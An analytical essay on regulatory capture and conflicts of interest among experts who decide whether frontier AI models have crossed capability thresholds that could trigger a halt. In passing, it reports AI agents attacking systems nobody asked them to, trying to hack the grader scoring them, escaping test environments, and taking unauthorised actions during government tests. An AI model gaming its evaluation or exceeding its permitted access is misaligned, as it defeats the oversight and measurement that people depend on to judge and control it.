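# Regulatory capture and conflicts of interest among experts who judge frontier AI capability

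## What has to be judged, who judges it now, and what capture means

A capability determination is an official or contractual judgment about whether an AI system has reached a stated level of ability. It is a halt finding if a yes would legally oblige the developer to stop or pause development or release. The people able to make these determinations come from a small field, and many of them have worked for the companies concerned, have taken their money, or hope to join them. Regulators of medicines, banks, patents and pollution have faced a similar difficulty for decades. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has succeeded in swaying a regulator's decisions in its favor.

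Suppose a law forbids further work on any model that can automate AI research, meaning it can do the job of the scientists and engineers who would build the next model. A panel of experts has a few weeks to decide whether a particular model can do this. The model belongs to a frontier developer (one of the companies, also called labs, that train the most capable general-purpose systems), and its successor is the company's main project. If the panel decides that the model can automate AI research, that project stops. Otherwise training continues, and if the panel was wrong, the next panel will have to judge a stronger model in less time.

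No instrument reads off the answer. A test records what a model did on certain tasks, with certain tools and a certain amount of effort from the people running it. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers failed to draw it out. A good score can mislead too: research includes deciding which experiment is worth running, and a set of short coding problems with known answers gives little evidence of that skill. Models can also interfere with the measurement. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so he is hardly a disinterested witness, though his essay links to an investigation by the outside evaluator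 METR.)

Two panels could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model "automates" research when it writes nearly all the code under human direction, or only when it can run the whole programme alone. Official vocabulary gives them little help. A presidential order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term for now incorporates the old statutory definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which would include a program that recommends films. The president gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a proper legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

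Six days before that order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill that uses nearly the same word to mean something else. As described in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Nobody can test the second condition directly, so the bill would also ban "precursor characteristics", among them the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. These are easier to test for, but they may set the threshold too low. Amodei's essay implies that current models are already capable of significant deception, so the bill, read literally, might ban products now on sale, and a panel would have to decide how much deception the legislators meant.

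Much of the evidence is held inside the company, such as unreleased versions, training records and logs of what agents did overnight. A panel without access to it can reach a wrong answer even if every member is honest and competent. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups told the Senate's leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models can do (ARI 2026). Their letter argues for binding rules, so they had reason to put the point strongly, but a European case supports them. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public store of software packages, and that the company failed to file the incident report EU law required.

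The incidents of that summer also made the matter pressing. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the US government settled the details of voluntary hacking tests for advanced models at the start of August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' systems. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. By then Amodei had called on the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by common safety standards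 and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at global coordination. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. Her article calls it a "pause", but Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training; companies would take adequate time to make their models safe, and third-party evaluators would confirm that they had. His proposal therefore gives evaluators a larger role but does not include a halt finding.

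### The bodies that judge now

The European Union has gone furthest in giving experts a formal role. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission recruited 60 experts, most of them academics, for renewable 24-month terms. They took up their posts in June 2026 and serve in a personal capacity. Article 68 of the Act requires them to be independent of any AI provider. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and they can send the AI Office a formal warning called a qualified alert.

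The European Commission's text of *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at the level of the whole Union, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, a class that carries extra duties. An alert has to set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and the experts may draw on information they gathered on their own initiative. The panel can decide by itself only whether to send the alert. Its work had barely begun by late 2026. After a special meeting on loss of control in October, members supplied questions for the AI Office's inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that members were still settling the scope of their first projects on 23 November.

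In the United States, the civilian testing body is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that it signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons. Its research blog has discussed cheating in tests of AI agents. NIST lists no power to stop a model among CAISSI's duties, but does list guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, an odd duty for a testing body. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing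 its research. PBS NewsHour's *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) is the one American official who has to make a capability determination. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the president signed in June 2026, calls for a secret set of tests of models' hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the director determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The consequence of crossing that level is mild. A developer that has joined the voluntary scheme gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

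That arrangement leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside in a position to catch an error. A public list of the hacking skills the government worries about would be useful to attackers, but that would not justify secrecy about procedure. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that in September, a month after finishing it, the White House had not released even the voluntary testing framework.

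Britain's AI Security Institute does similar technical work, but its standing is clearer. Ministers set it up in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute, as a research body and not a regulator. It tests models that developers give it access to, publishes and advises.

Private organisations do much of the remaining testing. METR, a Californian non-profit, is a third-party evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or safety practices. It measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can finish on their own. Amodei names METR as an example of the embedded evaluators he wants, whose staff would have continuing, employee-like access inside a company. Anthropic has committed to admitting such a team. METR is not a public body, and its findings bind a developer only as far as the developer has agreed.

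Demand for such work is growing quickly. Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

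### Whether an expert finding can stop a model

As of early December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the US order on frontier models requires a developer to stop because experts have found its system too capable. The European procedure comes closest to doing so.

If the panel sends an alert, the Commission may investigate after informing the board of member states' representatives. *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. It also allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, including panel members, to evaluate it, and to request access to the model, including its source code. A provider that refuses access faces a fine. *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission may make them binding and close the case.

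The law uses "may" for each of these steps, so an alert from 60 experts does not compel any action. The Commission can also request a withdrawal without an alert, wherever it finds this "necessary and appropriate". Someone who wanted to prevent a European halt would therefore gain at least as much by influencing the Commission as by influencing the scientists.

Another gap is that restriction, withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on a market, whereas a lab might use a research-automating model only in-house, to build the next one. Soares found experts divided over how far the AI Office's powers, which took effect in August, reach models still in testing. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told her that the Act is "product legislation". The Commission answers that a provider's duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. That is a good answer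 about duties to assess and reduce risk, but it does not settle whether the Commission can order a company to stop using something it never sold. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the EU's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the same doubt about models that escape from tests.

In the United States, by contrast, Order 14409 says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The government may nonetheless be requiring approval in practice. Hashim and colleagues remark in a newsletter that one of the new bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release and so "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A passing remark is weak evidence for such a large claim. If it is right, American developers already wait for a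 permission that has no basis in statute and no published standard.

Four proposals in Congress would supply the statute, but none had become law by early December. The MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act and a draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations, and would give the government power to block dangerous models. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. A board would give the department scientific and technical advice, but the department would make the decisions, much as in Brussels.

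### Conflict, bias, corruption and capture

A conflict of interest is a secondary interest, such as shares, a job prospect or a family tie, that risks distorting a person's official judgment. It exists whether or not the judgment goes wrong. A panel member whose husband owns stock in the developer has a conflict from the day she joins, even if she later votes for the halt.

Bias is the distortion itself. The same member is biased if she places a borderline test result below the line when she would have placed it above had her husband owned nothing. She may be sincere. Nobody, including her, can detect the bias from that single vote, so researchers look for it in the pattern of many votes.

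Corruption needs a bargain. A developer offers a member money, or a post next year, in exchange for a no, and she accepts. That is bribery, and a crime. (The boundary is less clean than this suggests, because some laws also punish an official who takes part in a decision despite a known financial interest, with no bribe anywhere in sight.)

Any of these can bias an expert for or against a halt. An expert who owns shares in a rival company has a reason to support a halt, and an expert whose reputation rests on warnings about AI may have one too.

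The revolving door is the movement of people between regulated companies and the bodies that judge them. It creates conflicts of interest involving both former employers and hoped-for future ones. Few regulators try to stop this movement altogether, because it also brings in people who know how a lab trains and tests its models. Instead, an expert with a conflict may be recused, which means standing aside from a particular decision. Or the expert may get a waiver, which is official permission to take part despite the conflict, usually on the ground that the body needs that person's knowledge. In a small field, if nearly every expert has a tie and gets a waiver, the recusal rule removes hardly anyone.

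Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own action, steers a public decision away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The term applies to the decision and the body that makes it, more than to any one member. A body can be captured without bribes or shareholdings, for instance if it sees only the records that developers choose to hand over. A panel whose members have many conflicts of interest can still reach the right answer, and a company that wins because the evidence supports its case has not captured the panel. Political pressure is a separate problem. If the White House put pressure on CAISI for its own reasons, that would damage the centre's independence, but it would be capture only if the industry had brought it about.

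Capture can also mean stricter rules. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. The suspicion is understandable, since a large company can often afford costs that would bankrupt a smaller one. A developer could benefit as much from a halt finding against a competitor as from a "not yet" finding on its own model.

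## How a regulator or expert panel comes to serve the firms it judges

The best-known theory of capture begins with how many people care about a rule and how much each of them has at stake. Take some invented figures. A rule is worth 1 billion dollars to five companies and costs 300 million citizens 5 dollars each. Society loses 500 million dollars on balance, but each company gains 200 million and will happily hire lobbyists, while hardly any citizen will give up an afternoon over 5 dollars. Stigler (1971) used this logic, which he took from the economist Mancur Olson, to explain how relatively small groups obtain the regulation they want. Regulation, he wrote, "is acquired by the industry" and works primarily for its benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

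Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) put the argument into mathematical form and developed a point Stigler had mentioned only in passing, that the cost of using politics limits how much the winners gain as well as how many of them there are. Later economists concluded from this that officials arbitrate among competing interests and do not always side with business.

A capability determination has the lopsided stakes that Stigler described. If the panel answers "not yet", one developer, its investors and its staff gain. If that answer is wrong, any loss will come later and be spread thinly across the public. The developer is therefore likely to be far better organised than the public. But a halt would also greatly benefit a few rivals, who can afford lobbyists too. On Peltzman's account, the developer would then probably get part of what it wants, perhaps a threshold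 set just above the model it is about to finish, or a definition of "automating research" with an exception that suits it.

Stigler's theory explains less about how an expert votes, because a scientist serving a two-year term on a panel doesn't need campaign money or votes as a politician does. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, note that his classic cases, weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations, came mostly from state legislatures. His theory is therefore a better guide to who will write the threshold and appoint the panel than to what the panel will do with the test results.

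### An official who can keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; journal version 1991) focuses instead on the official. Its model has a firm, an agency and Congress. The firm is a monopoly that knows whether its costs are low or high. Congress does not know and relies on the agency to find out. The agency investigates and learns either the truth or nothing. If it finds evidence, it can pass it on or claim that it found none. It cannot forge evidence, so it can influence the outcome only by withholding what it found.

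A low-cost firm makes more money if the agency stays silent about its costs. As long as Congress is unsure whether the firm's costs are low or high, it has to offer terms that even a high-cost firm could accept, and the low-cost firm keeps the difference, which economists call an informational rent. A high-cost firm has no such rent to protect, so it does not mind what the agency reports.

The firm can share its gain with the official in several ways. Cash is the crudest and not the usual one. Laffont and Tirole also list the hope of a job, personal friendship, refraining from public criticism, and help from politicians with influence over the agency. Whichever way it chooses, the firm must spend 1 + λ dollars to give the official a benefit she values at 1 dollar, where λ covers the legal risk, her preference for money over benefits such as dinners, and her discomfort at betraying a public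 trust.

Let G be what the firm gains from her silence. The most that can reach her is then G/(1 + λ). Write k for 1/(1 + λ), the share that gets through, and R for the extra reward she receives for reporting what she found. She reports truthfully only if

R ≥ kG.

In a hypothetical case, a developer stands to gain 10 billion dollars if an official buries a result that would halt its next model. Bribery is a crime and a job offer the week after the vote would look terrible, so k, the share of that gain the developer can pass to her, is only 0.1%, but that is still 10 million dollars.

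R counts only the difference that honesty makes, so a salary she receives either way adds nothing to it, however generous. This somewhat weakens the common proposal to keep regulators honest by paying them well. High pay does help if she would lose the job when caught, but then the threat of losing it is what deters her. Conscience lowers k, because an official who hates the idea of a payoff values it less, and k is zero for someone no offer could tempt.

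The number of panel members who can publish a result also matters. Suppose seven members have seen the result and any one of them could publish it alone. The developer must then pay all seven from the same 10 million dollars, so each can receive at most about 1.4 million. If only the chair may publish, she can receive the full 10 million.

In the model, Congress counters collusion by rewarding the agency for evidence and by reducing what the firm can gain from silence. To reduce that gain, it gives the firm a contract closer to simple repayment of its costs, which leaves less rent to protect but also less reason to be efficient. Nobody ends up paying a bribe, but the threat of collusion still does harm by making the contract less efficient, which is why Laffont and Tirole call attempts at capture the "tip of the iceberg". A halt law could likewise reduce G by making less depend on one finding,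 for example by ordering a three-month pause and a new test instead of an indefinite stop. However, this would weaken the halt when the danger is real.

An interest group's influence also depends on whether it gains when the official hides evidence. In one version of the model, environmentalists suffer from pollution that rises with the firm's output. Congress holds output down when it is ill-informed, so the environmentalists also want evidence hidden, and their pressure adds to the firm's rather than offsetting it. Consumers who want high output have no influence, because they are better off with the truth and the official can only offer to withhold it.

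Under a halt law, who gains from suppressing the panel's evidence depends on what happens when the panel reports nothing. If training may continue until the panel finds danger, the developer profits from silence about an alarming result. If training must stop until the panel finds that the model is below the legal threshold, the developer needs the evidence released, and a rival might pay to suppress a reassuring result. Reversing the burden of proof therefore shifts the temptation to a different company, while removing the panel's discretion would eliminate it. Laffont and Tirole found that stronger interest groups make it more attractive for Congress to deal with a firm only if it accepts low-cost terms, and to shut it down otherwise, because that policy requires no report. A flat ban on training runs above a certain size would work similarly, but it would stop harmless models along with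 dangerous ones.

The model makes two assumptions that fit AI badly. First, it assumes that evidence is "hard", meaning that an official can hide it but cannot misstate it. A log of what an agent did overnight is hard evidence, but whether the log amounts to "automating AI research" is a judgment, which an expert can shade in either direction without anyone being able to prove it. Laffont and Tirole found that when information is soft in this sense, it may help to use one interest group as a counterweight to another. Second, the model assumes that the agency's chance of learning the truth depends only on its own budget, but in a capability determination it also depends heavily on what the developer lets the panel see. More generally, Carpenter and Moss complain that theorists in this tradition offered few empirical tests.

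### Too many documents, or too few

An agency may end up serving the industry it regulates even if its officials are incorruptible. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how, using the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules on pollution and toxic substances. When a US agency makes a rule, it must by law consider everything that anyone submits. Unlike courts, which limit the length of lawyers' briefs, agencies set no limit on the length of submissions. Wagner calls this lack of screening "filter failure".

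A company with engineers and lawyers can therefore send letters, memoranda, technical comments and petitions for as long as the process lasts, and may sue at the end. Campaign groups cannot keep up and drop out, sometimes halfway through, because their donors will pay for a fight about poisoned water but not for one about the calibration of a monitoring device. The agency is left with a record that comes mostly from the industry, and it fears the industry will sue. It probably gives way on some points, though perhaps not all, and staff with a deadline may be relieved to let the industry do the drafting. Wagner stresses that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the company is not trying to manipulate anyone.

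A panel of ten with three weeks to review 200,000 pages of logs could not read them all. At two minutes a page, the reading would take about 6,700 hours, and ten people working full time would have only 1,200. The panel would have to ask the developer's staff which pages matter, because they are the people who know. It could have an AI model read the rest, but the best model for the job may well be the developer's own.

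Wagner's evidence comes from open proceedings in which anyone may file. A capability determination would be more secretive, so a panel might suffer from too little information as easily as from too much. She counts secrecy as another way of making it harder to take part. Too little or too much information would leave the panel dependent on the company's own account of its model, and a check of the members' finances would not detect either problem.

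A regulator can depend on an industry without being captured by it, however. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators in complicated fields may appear to favour industry even while they pursue the public interest, because they need what the industry knows. The result may be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it alone. A panel that accepts a developer's explanation of a strange test score may be doing the best it can, but its decision would look the same to outsiders if the explanation were false.

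Wagner suggests panels of scientific advisers as one counterweight, since they could stop an agency from attending too narrowly to one set of interests. A panel that judges AI capability would be such a body, but it would need its own way to filter what developers submit, perhaps a rule that the developer must index its evidence and make its case in fifty pages.

### Identity, status and friendship

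James Kwak, a law professor, examined why American bank regulators had been so obliging to banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In one of his cases, a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the suit, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main regulator of national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This classification freed the bank from California's limits on the fees, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator.

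Jobs and money may explain some of this. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, raises the more interesting possibility that many regulators sincerely believed deregulation was good for the public, partly because of the people they spent time with. He calls this cultural capture. Engstrom (2013) contrasts cultural capture, in which an industry gets regulators to think the way it does, with the classic account, in which some interests keep winning because they find it easier to organise.

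Kwak starts with identity, arguing that people trust members of their own group more, even when the group means very little. In one experiment, participants in a Swiss military officer training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Kwak sees the same effect in banking. In 2010 a team setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. "No, I'm one of you," replied the person, who worked for a bank regulator.

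Status can influence regulators in a similar way. In one study, experimenters labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, though they chose them more or less at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also mentions a society where people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs, even though skill at hunting isn't thought to make anyone better at governing. Regulators also listen more readily to people they know socially, such as other parents at their children's school.

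A panel member may have trained alongside the developer's scientists, consider them the best in the field and expect to see them at the next conference. If the developer's head of testing tells her that a poor score reflects a real limit of the model and that nobody held back in the test, she may have no way to check this before the vote. She will probably believe him a little more readily than she would a stranger, and in a borderline case that could decide her vote.

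The same mechanism can push experts towards supporting a halt to AI development. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the EPA, where recruits are likely to arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. An expert whose friends all regard advanced AI as a mortal danger might accept an alarming test result too quickly, and would not feel biased either.

This account is more persuasive than its evidence warrants. The experiments show favouritism in games for small sums among people with little at stake. We can only infer that favouritism also sways a regulator who has months to think, colleagues who argue back and a reputation to lose, though I think that is more sensible than assuming regulators are immune.

 

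Kwak does not claim to have proved cultural capture. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak conceded that every regulatory decision has too many causes to isolate one, and that data on such things as whose children go to school together are hard to find.

Culture can also shape a whole profession's views before anyone picks a panel from it. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the economist Luigi Zingales on whether academic economists are captured. If they are, an agency that relies on their supposedly neutral advice will lean towards industry even if its own staff have done nothing wrong.

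### How a private stake moves the bar

Even an impartial expert has to decide how sure she must be before she calls a model dangerous. Let p be her estimate of the probability that it is dangerous, F the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from a missed danger, and b whatever she personally loses by calling it dangerous.

If she says yes, she loses b for certain, and with probability 1 − p the halt was needless. Her expected cost is (1 − p)F + b. If she says no, the expected cost is pM. She therefore says yes when

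(1 − p)F + b < pM,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (F + b)/(F + M).

Suppose a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so F = 1 and M = 9. With no private stake, the bar is 1/10, and she should call for a halt once she thinks danger is more than 10% likely. With b = 3, the bar rises to 4/10. If she gains by saying yes, as a shareholder in a rival might, b is negative and the bar falls.

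| Private cost of saying yes (b) | Probability of danger needed for a yes | Her answer if she thinks danger 25% likely |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | Yes |
| 0 | 10% | Yes |
| 3 | 40% | No |
| 9 | 100% | No |

When the probability of danger is 25%, the expected public loss is 2.25 if the expert says no and 0.75 if she says yes. The expert with b = 3 still says no. Outsiders cannot tell her from a colleague with no stake who thinks the probability is 8%.

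A b of 3 means that she minds her own loss three times as much as she minds a false alarm that burdens other people. The loss need not be a large sum of money or come from a gift. Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator would like to serve the public but fears political or legal retaliation, and that fear also makes b positive. Fear of blame for a catastrophe lowers b, so b is best read as the net effect of all such pressures.

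Cultural capture can lead her to the same "no" even when b is zero. If trust in the developer's scientists lowers her estimate from 25% to 8%, it falls below the proper bar. Or she may come to see a halt as they do, as a disaster for science, and set F at 4, which raises the bar to 4/13, or about 31%, above her original estimate. Selling her shares would change neither her lowered estimate nor her value for F. Wagner's flood of documents acts earlier, on the evidence she uses to form her estimate.

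### What it takes to prove capture

Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's true purpose from its effects, by looking at who gains and who loses. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that this method is flawed because every regulation moves income from some people to others, so researchers who look for winners will always find some.

Carpenter and Moss require more of anyone who alleges capture. The person should first say what the public interest required, in terms definite enough for others to dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. Finally, there must be evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Their definition also requires that regulation go the industry's way "consistently or repeatedly".

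By that standard, a single halt decision would almost never prove capture. Investigators would need a series of decisions and a criterion set in advance. If a law required a halt at a 10% chance of danger, and a panel recorded its estimates and kept clearing models at 25%, the shift would be visible. If the law's only test were "too capable", the panel could always reply that it had interpreted the words differently. Investigators would still need evidence from letters, meetings or testimony to show the developer's part in the shift.

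Most accusations of capture rest on little evidence, often only on contact, such as an official having dinner with an executive or taking a job in the industry a year after a friendly vote. Carpenter and Moss compare this to convicting a son of murdering his father because neighbours heard them quarrelling a few days earlier. Regulators also learn their job through contact with the industry. Carpenter and Moss's favourite example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it would in time come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence that the commission was captured, but it shows only that a lawyer with an interest in the matter expected it to be.

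The evidence does not support some famous claims of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no sign of improper pressure. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

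Kwak replies that influence through friendship and esteem leaves little trace, and that ignoring it because it is hard to test would protect regulation only from bribery. Carpenter and Moss admit that their insistence on intent may cause researchers to miss real cases, but they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake. Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. An accusation that a particular panel has been captured should meet the strict standard, but a plausible risk is enough to justify rules for a future panel, just as a court need not prove that a judge would favour his brother before it gives the brother's case to someone else.

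The strict standard can also be used politically. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a critical review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, predicted that the book would influence people who never read it more than those who did, as its careful scholarship was used in political arguments. A developer accused of pressuring a panel would probably cite the book in its defense.

Reviewers have long found theories of capture more impressive than the evidence for them. In *Theories of Economic Regulation*, Posner (1974) thought the economists' version of capture the most promising account of regulation available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it. Moss and Carpenter quote a 2006 review in which the economist Ernesto Dal Bó still called evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". They judged this broadly right when they wrote,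 though less so than before. In *Bank Lobbying*, Igan and Lambert (2019) were still discussing whether and how bank lobbying leads to capture.

ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) makes a stronger claim, describing the evidence of political distortion as overwhelming. The two verdicts can be reconciled. There is good evidence that powerful companies bend policy, but it is much harder to establish that a particular company deliberately bent a particular decision against a defined public interest. ProMarket also rejects the conclusion, drawn by many of Stigler's followers, that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

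Carpenter and Moss respond to that conclusion by distinguishing weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less beneficial, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it entirely. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare.

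The panel that demands a 40% chance of danger when 10% should suffice is probably a case of weak capture. It clears many models it ought to stop, but it still stops one it thinks 60% likely to be dangerous, which would go ahead if there were no panel. The capture becomes strong if the panel's approval does harm of its own, for example because a government that would otherwise have stepped in takes "not yet" as a reason to stay out. Olney saw in 1892 why this would appeal to the railroads, because a commission could satisfy the public's demand for supervision while the supervision remained "almost entirely nominal".

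## What a halt would cost, and how companies and governments press on the finding

Anthropic's finances are the best guide to what a halt would cost a developer, because the company had to publish them before its initial public offering. Its revenue was 17 billion dollars between July and September 2026, up from 1.4 billion in the same months of 2025, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating costs were slightly higher, leaving an operating loss of 567 million. It has also committed to spending about 895 billion dollars, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), that total excludes another 150 to 175 billion in estimated computing payments.

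The 895 billion dollars Anthropic has promised to pay is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. On 30 September it had 146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and a share sale on 19 November raised another 81 billion. Together these could cover about a quarter of that amount. The rest must come from customers and investors, many of whom expect each model to be better than the last.

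Even a short halt is expensive for a company with fixed commitments, because it keeps paying for computers it is not allowed to use. Suppose a developer needs $7 billion of computing to train its next model over three months, and a panel stops the training for three months just as it begins. If the developer rents computers by the week, it can stop renting and spend the $7 billion later, so it loses only time. If it has signed a ten-year lease, it pays $7 billion for the three idle months and another $7 billion for the three months in which it trains the model.

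Anthropic plans to replace computing bought under short-term contracts with long-term leases. It blames its operating loss mainly on the short-term contracts, which cost far more than its multi-year deals. The change makes business sense, but each new lease makes a later halt more expensive. The company could reduce the loss by using idle chips to serve customers, since a halt on training need not stop it from selling finished models, but those models lose value as rivals improve. Lower prices on new versions and contractual discounts already cost Anthropic about 600 million dollars of revenue between the second and third quarters.

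Shareholders would bear much of the loss. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the company's value at 1.3 trillion dollars, while *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (Inquisitr, 2026) puts it at 1.5 trillion, probably because the two count different sets of shares. On the lower figure, a finding that called for a halt and took 10% off the share price would cost shareholders 130 billion dollars. If the company could pay an official even a thousandth of that to bury the finding, she would receive 130 million dollars.

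Selling shares to the public also changes who loses from a halt. In Stigler's theory, a few companies care intensely about a rule and everyone else barely notices it. But once pension funds hold a developer's shares, some of the people the halt is meant to protect also have a financial interest in a finding that it is not yet needed. A panel's draft finding would be worth a great deal to anyone who could trade on it before publication.

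Other developers have similar exposure. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, raised 75 billion dollars in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was preparing a trillion-dollar share sale. OpenAI's suppliers also have a lot to lose from a halt. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it had contracted to buy a further 250 billion dollars of cloud computing from Microsoft.

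Yet the leading companies have survived short pauses in training. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident in July (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its Claude Mythos 5 model during a British government test. Eleven weeks after this disclosure, Anthropic held the largest initial public offering in history.

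Anthropic later delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A lab can still absorb a few weeks' delay when it chooses the timing, but a halt finding would be harsher because the company could not choose the date and might not know when the halt would end.

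### The contract that depended on an expert verdict

Large sums have already depended on whether experts would judge an AI system to have reached a stated level of ability. Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms through seven years of announcements. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

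The charter's definition was too vague for a contract because it did not specify which work counted, how much of it was "most", or who would measure the performance. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about 100 billion dollars.

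Profit is a poor measure of a model's capability, though it is easier to count. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but the company still made an operating loss because its costs had grown too. A developer with a very capable model could stay below a profit threshold for years by spending more on computers. The reported test was also whether the systems *could* earn the money, so someone would still have had to make a forecast.

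Under the companies' new agreement of October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several valuable terms of the agreement depended on the panel's verdict.

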